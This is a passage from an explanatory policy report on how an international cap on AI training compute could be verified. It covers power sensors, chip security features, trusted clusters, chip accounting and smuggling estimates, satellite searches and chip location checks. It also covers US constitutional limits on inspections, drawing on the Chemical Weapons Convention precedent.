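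- The test model had 168 million parameters. Llama 3 405B has about 2,400 times as many, and training a model of that size requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.
- Each sensor covered one chip. Kimpson did not test a sensor shared by several chips, which would be cheaper.
- The permitted work came from a single model. A cloud provider runs jobs for many customers, and the reference would need to include all of them.
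- The evasion strategies did not adapt to the detector, as a government's engineers would try to do. The disguise that had been hardest for earlier classifiers was not among them.

Monitoring a random sample of chips would reduce the cost. If 5% of the chips were doing prohibited work, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. But an operator could see which cables had sensors clamped to them and keep prohibited work away from the monitored chips. The inspectorate would therefore have to put sensors everywhere and keep secret which readings it analyzed.

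### Security features built into chips

A chip can also produce evidence of what it was used for. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log each job and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted while approved code processes it, so inspectors could run an agreed test without seeing the firm's model.

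This approach gives inspectors the most direct view of the computation, and the firm has to reveal little beyond signed records and test results. But everyone has to trust the companies that designed and made the chips, so Chinese officials would have to rely on Nvidia and American officials on Huawei.

Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. But the technology's security record is poor for treaty verification, which has to withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues note that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's comparable products in 2024. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed, so a secure system might require replacing millions of chips.

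*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current versions are usually impractical for training the largest models and offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip. They prove mathematically that a computation took place as claimed, without revealing its contents. Producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than the original work. The workshop report describes rapid progress for inference, but proofs of how much computation went into training are less developed.

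### A data center both sides can trust

Re-running a firm's training and examining its network traffic require a place to analyze extremely sensitive records. Human inspectors with full access could read them on the firm's premises, but few firms would agree to that. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" in which each side controls the part it cares about most.

The inspectorate provides, guards and operates the chips, so it can rely on the results. The firm controls what leaves the room. It monitors the cables, searches staff on their way out and may enclose the room in metal to block radio signals. Large amounts of data can go in, but only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", comes out.

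The facility could be much smaller than the clusters it checks. Repeating 60 of 10,000 segments takes 0.6% of the original computation. For the 29-day run on 100,000 chips, that is 600 chips working for 29 days. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, the chips would cost $18 million. Re-running enough work to account for most of a site's activity would cost far more.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side bring its own computers to repeat the work. The parties compare the results before releasing them, so neither has to trust the other's chips. If the results differed, both would know something was wrong, but not necessarily whose machine was at fault.

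The arrangement is still a heavy burden on the firm, which has to send its model to a building full of someone else's hardware. It also can't detect omissions by itself.

### Which methods are independent

Baker and colleagues describe these methods, along with three that rely on people, as six "layers" of verification. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could provide meaningful evidence alone, and that combining them would protect against the failure of any one.

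| Layer | Source of evidence | What the firm provides | Who has to trust whom | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Job logs signed by the chip | Signed logs and test results | Both sides trust the chip's designer and manufacturer | On the market, but probably breakable by a state |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips or across the site's boundary | Access to cables, and stored traffic on request | Both sides trust the tap | Early pilot on one rack |
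| Power and current sensors, combined with re-running | Electrical readings and repeated segments | Access to the power supply, plus code, data and saved states | Both sides trust the sensors and the machines that repeat the work | Single-chip tests and simulations |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Freedom for staff to report | Staff trust the promised protection | Established in other fields; effectiveness unclear |
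| Interviews | Answers from staff | Access to staff | Inspectors judge whether staff are truthful | Established in other fields; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Nothing | Other states trust the agency's account | In use; effectiveness unclear |

Some layers are more independent than others. A design flaw in an AI chip would defeat the first layer but have little effect on a tap or a current sensor. Taps and sensors would probably both send their data to the same trusted cluster, so someone who corrupted that cluster could defeat both. Whistleblower programs and interviews rely on the same employees, so both might fail if only a few loyal people knew about a hidden run.

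Sensors and staff are the most independent sources of evidence. An engineer who helped disguise a training run could report it even if every sensor had missed it, and a sensor could detect a run that staff were afraid to report. A government that controlled both the building and the staff could still interfere with either source.

Adding layers of verification helps only if they cover the goal that inspectors check least well, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a cheater will choose that one. On a declared cluster, re-running logged jobs can make it hard to lie about them. A cheater would do better to leave a job out of the log, and inspectors would then depend on taps and sensors, which are less mature.

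### Prototypes in late 2026

The published experiments on current sensors cover very few chips and laboratories. Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp all worked with an H200 hosted by Amodo, a British hardware engineering company. Repeating their work on other chips and in other laboratories would show how far the results generalize.

Amodo is also building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so the site is a more demanding test than a developer's own demonstration. Both projects are far smaller than a commercial training cluster.

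Research has advanced further on inference than on training. According to the workshop report, current methods could prove which version of a model is running. AI companies have their own reason to want this, since it would help them detect tampering, and Anthropic has committed to building a prototype. The report leaves evidence about training, including how much computation the training used, to future research, and concludes that many of the methods are not yet ready for large-scale use.

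*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay for researchers, describes what it would take to stop clusters declared for inference from being used for much training. Any one of three measures might be enough, two of which are accounting for more than 95% of a cluster's computation and wiping its memory every few minutes. The essay's author knew of no prototype that had met any of these thresholds. Even 95% would be too little to enforce a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, as the earlier example of 5,000 diverted chips showed.

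## Checking that no cluster has been left out

A firm could pass every check at its declared clusters while training a prohibited model in a building it had not declared. To find it, an inspectorate would need evidence independent of the firm's declaration. It could count the chips that exist and check where they all went, or it could search for the buildings, electricity use and purchases that a large cluster requires.

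### Accounting for the chips

Counting chips is attractive because so few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart wrote their 2024 paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and MIRI's *Summary* of it recommends tracking chips rather than data centers for this reason. Many data centers also do no AI training at all. For one country, the calculation is:

chips made or imported − exported − retired − lost = chips that should be at declared sites

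Here is an invented example. Each margin is the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

| | Chips | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Made or imported | 1,000,000 | ±10,000 |
| Exported | 300,000 | ±6,000 |
| Retired | 50,000 | ±5,000 |
| Lost or broken | 10,000 | ±2,000 |
| Expected at declared sites | 640,000 | |
| Counted at declared sites | 636,000 | ±3,000 |

The inspectors' count is 4,000 chips short. If the errors are independent, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 13,200 chips. The shortfall is within that margin, so it could be a clerical error, but adding the margin to the shortfall means about 17,000 chips could be missing. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier, 17,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 17 days and 10²⁶ in 170 days.

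Counting the declared chips perfectly would barely reduce the combined margin of error, which would still be 12,800 chips. Most of the uncertainty comes from the production and export figures, so extra inspectors would be more useful at factories and ports than in the data halls.

Assuming that the errors are independent is also optimistic. A government that wanted to hide chips would skew every figure in the same direction, for example by overstating both exports and retirements. The margins would then add up to 26,000, and as many as 30,000 chips could be missing. Inspectors could reduce that number by watching operators destroy retired chips and by matching serial numbers instead of totals, which would let them search for particular chips, each with a last known owner.

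### The gap at Megaspeed

Real records are much worse than those in the example. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia servers to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which left more than a third unaccounted for. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

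At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire 2026) describes his answers as evasive. Nvidia may not have a complete answer, because chip designers often sell to a server manufacturer, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. An inspectorate would need the sales records of every company in the chain.

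Chips can also sit in storage. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. Their combined computing power roughly equals Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. A treaty that required states to declare only working clusters would miss such a stockpile until the chips were installed and running.

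### Searching from above

Large data centers are hard to hide because, as Epoch AI notes, they need massive cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye studied this equipment at Huawei's Horinger campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In one zone the roofs have far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded that those buildings probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Elsewhere they saw what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, and colored "ghosts" around fan blades, which meant the fans were turning.

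Estimating computing power from cooling equipment introduces errors. Epoch AI's researchers told the news site TechSpot that capacity estimates can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans run. The images also can't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips and inferred the mix of Ascend models from estimated sales, allowing four months between sale and installation.

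The result depends heavily on that assumption. At Abilene's ratio of computing power to electricity, the 286 MW at Horinger would support about 350,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye estimate 81,000, with one of the four AI buildings not yet running. A campus full of smuggled Nvidia chips might look much the same from above.

Outsiders have had few chances to test such estimates. *Largest AI Data Center*, a June 2026 analysis of Epoch AI's data, notes that only a few sites, such as Colossus 1 and 2, have disclosed their chip types and numbers. Epoch AI used those disclosures to make its estimates, so the disclosures are not an independent check on its accuracy. These sites are also among the best-documented data centers in the world, and errors would probably be larger for a site whose owner was trying to mislead observers.

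Finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI's directory covered less than half of the world's AI compute in September 2026 and has since grown to 96 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news outlets, third-party databases and social media among the sources used to find sites, so the directory is more likely to include projects whose owners publicize them. An intelligence agency with its own satellites could search more systematically, but it would still need a way to tell a data center from other industrial buildings.

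Small clusters may be impossible to find by satellite. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing capacity, the hardware for 5,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 4 MW, which is within the range of an ordinary factory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for waste heat with infrared cameras, but warns that a government could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Satellites would therefore be much more useful for enforcing a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP than one of 10²⁴.

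### Electricity and building plans

An inspectorate could also look for electricity use that no declared site explains. Economists have similarly compared energy consumption with reported growth to question China's GDP figures. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse measurements to reveal only large violations, and point out that a government could try to hide a data center inside a power plant.

Grid operators' data is also becoming less complete because many data centers plan to generate their own power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity for this purpose. Inspectors would need records of gas deliveries as well as grid data.

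Building plans could provide an earlier warning, because permits often describe a site's generators, cooling and grid connection before any chips arrive. A treaty could require governments to report every new building above a certain electrical capacity and let inspectors compare the plans with the finished building. This approach would work less well for a cluster in a converted warehouse. Even the United States would have to improve its records first. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) says he abandoned an article because there was no reliable figure for how many data centers were built in 2025.

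### Customs records, money and informants

Chips that cross a border should appear in the customs records of both countries. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but customs records give the value of servers, not the number of AI chips in them.

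Searches of more detailed records have found much less. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips. Trade data showed 50 suspicious shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years. Kondi concludes that these findings almost certainly understate the total.

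Much of this evidence exists because selling US-restricted chips is legal within China, so the Chinese side had little reason to hide it. If China agreed to a training cap and wanted to break it, its officials could stop publishing the customs and procurement records that researchers now use.

Financial records might have raised suspicions about Megaspeed. McGuire reports that it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, no customers and no experience running data centers, then obtained billions of dollars in financing and spent it on AI chips. In another case, US prosecutors allege that a company was buying far more servers than it had room to store or use. Inspectors could routinely compare a buyer's orders with its finances and floor space, though front companies would make this harder.

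Some of the people who build, supply or run a secret cluster might report it. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for verified tips, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. A government could respond by keeping the team small and cutting off its contact with outsiders.

Nobody knows what share of hidden chips these sources reveal together, and estimates of smuggling can depend heavily on that share. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. To estimate the total, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of diversion, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each sold. The two medians,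 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about undetected diversion.

### Asking a chip where it is

A chip could help confirm its own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, and the chip returns proof of its identity. The signal can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers from the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away.

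Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared several ways of locating chips. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four of their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of the more than 10 million scenarios the researchers simulated. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

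In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements in a proposed US law "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

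On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Even if those were all among Nvidia's fastest recent models, they would equal only about 1% of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The software combines readings from the servers with signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

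Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites CSET's estimate that signal-delay checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the proposed law, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles.

Either figure is good enough for export controls, which mostly depend on the country a chip is in. Verifying a training cap also requires knowing which building it is in. An American firm could move chips from a declared data center to an undeclared one ten miles away, and the check might not detect the move. The check also can't identify who is using a chip.

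A determined government might also fake a chip's location. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself. A computer near the server could then answer in the chip's place. Inspectors would need to visit any chip that doesn't answer at all, since they couldn't otherwise tell whether it was stolen or broken. How easily they could enter a suspected site would depend on each country's law.

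### Two national totals

The American total is easier to establish because American companies buy most of their AI chips from a few designers. An inspectorate could use the designers' and TSMC's records to trace most of the chips to five hyperscalers. Resold chips would be harder to trace. McGuire points out, for example, that Chinese firms' American subsidiaries can legally buy advanced chips inside the United States.

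China's computing power comes from four sources, each of which needs different evidence.

| Source | Public estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | About 1.5 million Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips sold by March 2026 | Outsiders estimate both production and sales |
| Legal imports | H20 chips equal to about 220,000 H100s before the United States restricted them in April 2025; later H200 imports are unclear | Approved chips may not have been shipped or installed |
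| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected |
| Chips rented abroad | No comparable estimate | The chips are in another country, and the customer may be hard to identify |

Even the first row is not purely domestic. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Inspectors who counted only chips made in Chinese factories would miss these.

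Chinese developers can train models on chips they rent abroad, which a count of hardware inside China does not include. Fortune (2025) relays a report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, intending to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Satellite images of China would not have revealed such a training run either. A US rule issued in November 2026 bars Chinese companies from renting large numbers of the chips they are not allowed to buy. Enforcing the rule requires knowing who the real customer is.

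Better records wouldn't fully protect the United States from suspicion, because its stock of chips is so large. The five hyperscalers held about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A 1% error in that count would be 140,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks. The same number would be about 7% of China's estimated stock.

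## Entering private premises under United States law

A common objection to international inspections is that the US Constitution would keep inspectors out of private data centers. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant backed by evidence of a crime before they enter a building. Inspectors would want to visit companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. They would also be foreign officials, and a treaty can't give them powers that the Constitution denies to the American government.

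The Supreme Court held in 1967 that the Fourth Amendment protects commercial buildings as well as homes, and American courts treat the Constitution as superior to any treaty. But not every search requires evidence against the company concerned. Regulators can enter on other grounds, and international inspectors already visit private chemical plants in the United States on those grounds.

### How chemical weapons inspectors get in

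The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces it, routinely inspects plants that governments have declared. A member state that suspects a breach can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not.

Before the Senate voted on the treaty, a government lawyer explained to a subcommittee why these inspections would be constitutional. The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) sets out a sequence:

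1. The government asks the owner for consent. If the owner agrees, no warrant is necessary.
2. If the owner of a declared plant refuses, the government applies for an administrative warrant. The judge does not need evidence of a violation, only proof that the government is following reasonable standards for choosing and inspecting plants.
3. If the owner of an undeclared site refuses and no administrative warrant is available, the government may need a criminal search warrant. That requires probable cause to believe that someone is violating the treaty or the law that implements it.

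Inspectors will sometimes be kept out because the evidence is too weak for a criminal warrant. The treaty allows this by letting a government follow its own constitution's rules on property and searches when it gives access for a challenge inspection. The Justice Department concluded that the United States could turn inspectors away on these grounds and still comply with the treaty.

Congress wrote most of this sequence into law in 1998. Under the warrant rules in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, an owner can refuse consent "for any reason or no reason". If the owner does, the government gives a judge a sworn statement that the treaty is in force, that the plant must report data, and that the OPCW selected it properly. For some types of plant, the OPCW must choose at random, with the odds weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. If the statement is complete, the judge must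 issue the warrant promptly, normally without hearing from the owner. Anyone who then willfully blocks or delays the inspection breaks the law.

The Justice Department thought an administrative warrant would be enough for a challenge inspection of a declared plant, but Congress required a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection that an owner refuses. As a result, a judge needs more evidence to admit inspectors to a declared plant that another country suspects than to one that a computer picked at random.

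### What the Supreme Court has allowed

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let workplace safety inspectors enter businesses without a warrant. It added that a warrant for such an inspection, known as an administrative warrant, could rest on neutral standards for choosing which businesses to inspect instead of evidence of a violation.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to enter an automobile junkyard without a warrant. It reasoned that owners in a closely regulated industry expect less privacy, and that a law that limits inspections clearly enough can take the place of a warrant.

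In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest records to the police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker first. The Court also said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

An inspectorate for AI would therefore do best to seek warrants under *Barlow's* rather than rely on *Burger* to inspect without them. Its inspections could still come largely as a surprise, because the government can apply for a warrant before the company knows that inspectors are coming.

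### The critics' objections

The treaty's opponents published most of their arguments before Congress passed the 1998 law, which addresses some of them. In the law review article *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Rotunda objected that the treaty promised inspectors "unimpeded access" and let them choose what to examine. Rotunda argued that if workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant, these more intrusive visits certainly did. Rotunda also denied that the treaty covered only closely regulated businesses, since it could apply to a soap factory or a private garage.

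These are good arguments against inspections without warrants, which Congress did not authorize when an owner refuses consent. Rotunda also wanted a warrant based on probable cause for every search, which *Barlow's* does not require for a routine regulatory inspection.

Rotunda also cited *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), in which the Court let environmental regulators photograph a chemical plant from the air. The Court stressed that the regulators had not entered the plant, and that Dow could expect privacy inside its covered buildings. By the same distinction, American officials looking for hidden clusters could probably photograph a data center's cooling towers without a warrant, but they would need consent or a warrant to see the chips.

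Pilon, a constitutional scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, told a Senate subcommittee that the exception for closely regulated industries was a mistake. In Pilon's view, the exception lets Congress escape the Fourth Amendment by regulating an industry heavily enough. This is a serious criticism of *Burger*, but it applies less to a system in which a judge approves each contested inspection.

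Pilon also endorsed the law professor John Yoo's argument that employees of an international organization cannot exercise federal power, including the power to search, because the Constitution's Appointments Clause reserves that power for officials ultimately answerable to the American people. Yoo suggested that a federal judicial officer could issue a warrant before the inspectors entered.

The 1998 law comes close to that solution. The US government applies for the warrant and a judge issues it. The U.S. Code also requires federal employees to accompany the inspectors, and with few exceptions one of them must be an FBI agent. The foreign inspectors examine the site and ask questions, while Americans exercise the legal power to enter. A law on AI inspections could copy this arrangement.

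Pilon thought a treaty changed enough to satisfy the Constitution would no longer catch violators. This seems too pessimistic for routine inspections, since a warrant that a judge must issue promptly is a small obstacle. The objection is stronger for challenge inspections. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, predicted that the Justice Department would usually be unable to meet the constitutional requirements for a warrant. Probable cause is harder to show when the accuser knows little about a secret site.

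The treaty's constitutional clause then protects the United States from a charge of non-compliance, but inspectors still don't learn what is in the building. Rotunda also objected that only the government can invoke the clause, so it doesn't protect the owner. Another of Rotunda's objections was that the clause may not be used to hide a violation, but inspectors can't tell whether that is happening without going in. Rotunda warned that other countries might use their own constitutions as an excuse to refuse inspections. If an AI treaty contained the same clause, every member could use it, so the United States would have to accept constitutional refusals from China too.

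Rotunda argued that an inspection system full of loopholes is harder to justify under the Fourth Amendment, a point that could become more important for AI than it was for chemicals. Rotunda inferred this from *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to pass a drug test, partly because candidates knew roughly when the test would be and could stop taking drugs beforehand. The case is only a loose precedent because Georgia's tests involved no warrant. Still, a company fighting an AI inspection would probably tell the judge how little the current methods can prove. Better sensors would therefore help the government defend inspections in court as well as carry them out.

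### Whether the chemical precedent covers AI

The Justice Department based its reasoning partly on the heavy regulation that chemical manufacturers already faced. It named four federal environmental laws that applied to most of the plants in question. AI developers have no comparable history of regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government actively opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced models.

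The federal government has begun to oversee AI developers more closely. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes the Trump administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. But a few months of such oversight is not the long tradition of regulation that the Supreme Court has looked for in mining or liquor sales.

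The government could base one reply on *Patel*, where the Court said that hotels, unlike the four industries on its list, do not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public. Government lawyers could argue that very large training runs do. A court might agree, but it would be unwise for a treaty to depend on that.

The lack of earlier regulation matters less for administrative warrants. The safety law in *Barlow's* covered ordinary workplaces of every kind, and the Court still accepted warrants based on a neutral plan. The Justice Department noted that the treaty and its implementing law would themselves supply the necessary standards and put declared plants on notice. Congress could do the same for AI by requiring owners to register every cluster above a certain size and setting rules for random selection. Routine inspections of declared clusters would probably be constitutional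 under such a law.

Consent may be harder to obtain from AI companies than from chemical companies, most of which the Justice Department expected to cooperate because their industry strongly supported the treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed work on controlling the pace of AI, but that is not an offer to admit foreign inspectors. The companies that own the buildings would also have to agree. Even domestic audits have met resistance. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the tech industry group NetChoice said the auditing rules in one draft could put trade secrets at risk.

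Undeclared clusters raise the hardest legal problem. The Justice Department expected to need a criminal warrant for an undeclared site because it assumed that such a site would usually fall outside the regulated industry. Congress could reduce the problem by defining the industry by a feature that is visible from outside. For example, if a law covered every data center with more than 20 megawatts of electrical capacity, whatever its owner said was inside, inspectors could include a large undeclared data center in their random draw and ask for an administrative warrant. No court has ruled on such a scheme for data centers, though it follows the logic of *Barlow's*.

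A law like that would miss a cluster of 5,000 chips in a converted factory, which might use only 4 megawatts. To enter the factory against the owner's wishes, the government would need probable cause. A satellite image of cooling equipment would rarely be enough, because most buildings that have it are used legally. Testimony from an engineer who had worked on a secret training run, or a shipment of missing chips traced to the address, would be much stronger evidence.

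If the evidence came from another country's intelligence agency, that country would have to show an American judge enough of it to be persuasive. It might drop the accusation rather than expose its source. The American government would also have to be willing to make the application. The President can refuse a chemical inspection on national security grounds under the U.S. Code.

### Short visits and permanent sensors

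The chemical rules are designed for occasional visits. A warrant must state the earliest start and the latest end of the inspection. The Justice Department told the Senate that most declared plants would receive no more than two routine inspections a year. For two large categories of plant, the law allows a combined total of 20 inspections a year nationwide. The government must try to notify the owner of a routine inspection within six hours of hearing of it from the OPCW.

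Two visits a year would help inspectors count chips and examine old records, but would be a poor way to catch a prohibited run in progress, since the 5,000 diverted chips in the earlier example could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP between visits. Six hours is also more than enough time to stop a job and delete its files.

Electrical current sensors and network taps would avoid these problems, but only if they stayed in place for months or years, so a warrant with an end date would suit them poorly. The simplest solution would be an agreement with each site, which the chemical rules already allow for inspections. Companies that refused would be harder to deal with, because Congress would then have to make permanent monitoring a condition of operating a large cluster.

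Rotunda argued that the government can't require people to give up Fourth Amendment rights in return for a benefit, and compared such a bargain to making public housing tenants accept police searches. But the Supreme Court has said that someone who enters a regulated industry in effect consents to its restrictions. The outcome for AI would probably depend on how narrow the monitoring was. A sensor that reported only power use would be easier to defend than a tap that copied everything on a cable.

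The government might also have to pay for the space its sensors occupy. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Court ruled that New York State had taken a landlord's property by making her accept cable television equipment on her building, even though the equipment was small. The Fifth Amendment doesn't forbid such takings, but it requires compensation. For a company that spends billions of dollars on a data center, compensation for a few sensors would be minor.

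### Customers who rent the computers

Permission to enter a building doesn't settle what inspectors may learn about the customers who use the machines inside. At Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the chips but OpenAI's models and data are on them, so OpenAI could claim a right to privacy even if Oracle let inspectors in.

In the law review article *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) distinguishes between usage figures and the content that customers store and process. Cloud companies collect usage figures, such as how many chips a customer rented and for how long, for their own business. Under the "third-party doctrine", people usually lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1979 to the telephone numbers a person had dialed, though not to the conversations. Lu concludes that the government could probably require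 cloud companies to report usage figures.

Training data, code and model parameters are more like the conversations. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, and they also offer confidential computing. Lu argues that customers who take these precautions can reasonably expect privacy, but the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create Fourth Amendment rights, because it resembles writing in a code or a foreign language. Lu replies that more recent decisions pay closer attention to how people depend on digital technology.

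The government couldn't easily avoid the Fourth Amendment by requiring cloud companies to do the searching. A private company can normally search its own systems without involving the Amendment, but if it does so mainly because the law compels it to, a court may treat it as an agent of the government. Lu thinks a duty to report what a company already knows would avoid this problem. A duty to scan customers' training runs might not, especially because the large cloud companies have given no public sign that they already scan them for their own purposes.

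A company's terms of service may not help either, because courts have disagreed on whether customers give up their privacy by accepting them. The three largest cloud companies state in their terms that customers control their own data, which makes it harder to claim that customers have consented.

The verification methods described earlier differ in how much they expose of a customer's work. Adding up a customer's chip-hours needs only usage figures. Repeating part of a training run requires the customer's code and data, and copying network traffic may capture them too. A power reading falls in between, because it reveals something about the work but not the data. If the courts followed Lu, the least intrusive methods would be available under ordinary reporting rules, while those that give the strongest evidence about a run would need a warrant or the customer's agreement.

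The Supreme Court has since strengthened digital privacy. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, it held 6–3 that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone user's location history from Google. The Court rejected the government's arguments that users had chosen to turn the location feature on and that two hours of data revealed too little to matter. Leahy, in *The ground shifts*, explains that both arguments would have helped an AI inspectorate too.

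The ruling makes it riskier to assume that customers lose their rights whenever they hand data to a company. It also suggests that inspectors couldn't avoid the Fourth Amendment by taking only a small sample of protected data. However, the Court was concerned with people's dependence on their phones and the government's power to reconstruct their movements. A company that rents 100,000 chips under a negotiated contract is in a very different position. Such a customer's total chip-hours are probably still reportable, though this is less certain than when Lu wrote.

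*Chatrie* also left open whether the search was reasonable, and Leahy notes that the case did not deal with regulatory inspections. If something counts as a search, the government needs proper authority for it, which an administrative warrant could provide.

### Reports and decryption as compelled speech

Lu raises a separate objection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose plain facts, so they would probably uphold a requirement to report a training run's dates and number of operations. They might look more strictly at a rule that made a company judge whether a customer's model might be used for malicious purposes, because the company would be giving an opinion.

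A training cap has an advantage here because it limits a quantity, so the necessary declarations are mostly figures, such as the numbers of chips, hours, parameters and tokens. Some questions would still require judgment, such as whether generating synthetic data counts as training, so the law would need precise definitions.

Lu also makes the more ambitious argument that the government can't make cloud companies write software to break their own encryption. Several courts have treated computer code as speech, and Lu argues that forcing a company to write such software would make it contradict its public promises about privacy. The question came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help it unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled it. Other scholars reply that code that merely performs a function is not protected speech.

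It is hard to predict who would win the dispute, but a well-designed treaty could mostly avoid it. The lab that trained a model has the keys to its own data, so the law could require the lab to provide the relevant records at a secure facility, without asking Oracle or Amazon to break into anything. If a lab that rents its chips refused, the law could require the cloud company to stop renting to it. Lu similarly recommends technology that shows regulators whether a customer has complied and reveals little else.

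### What Congress would have to enact

As with the chemical weapons treaty, Congress would have to pass a law to carry out a training cap. The law would need to include at least:

- a duty for the owners, operators and users of large clusters to make declarations, with penalties for false ones
- neutral rules for selecting sites, and administrative warrants for cases where the owner refuses
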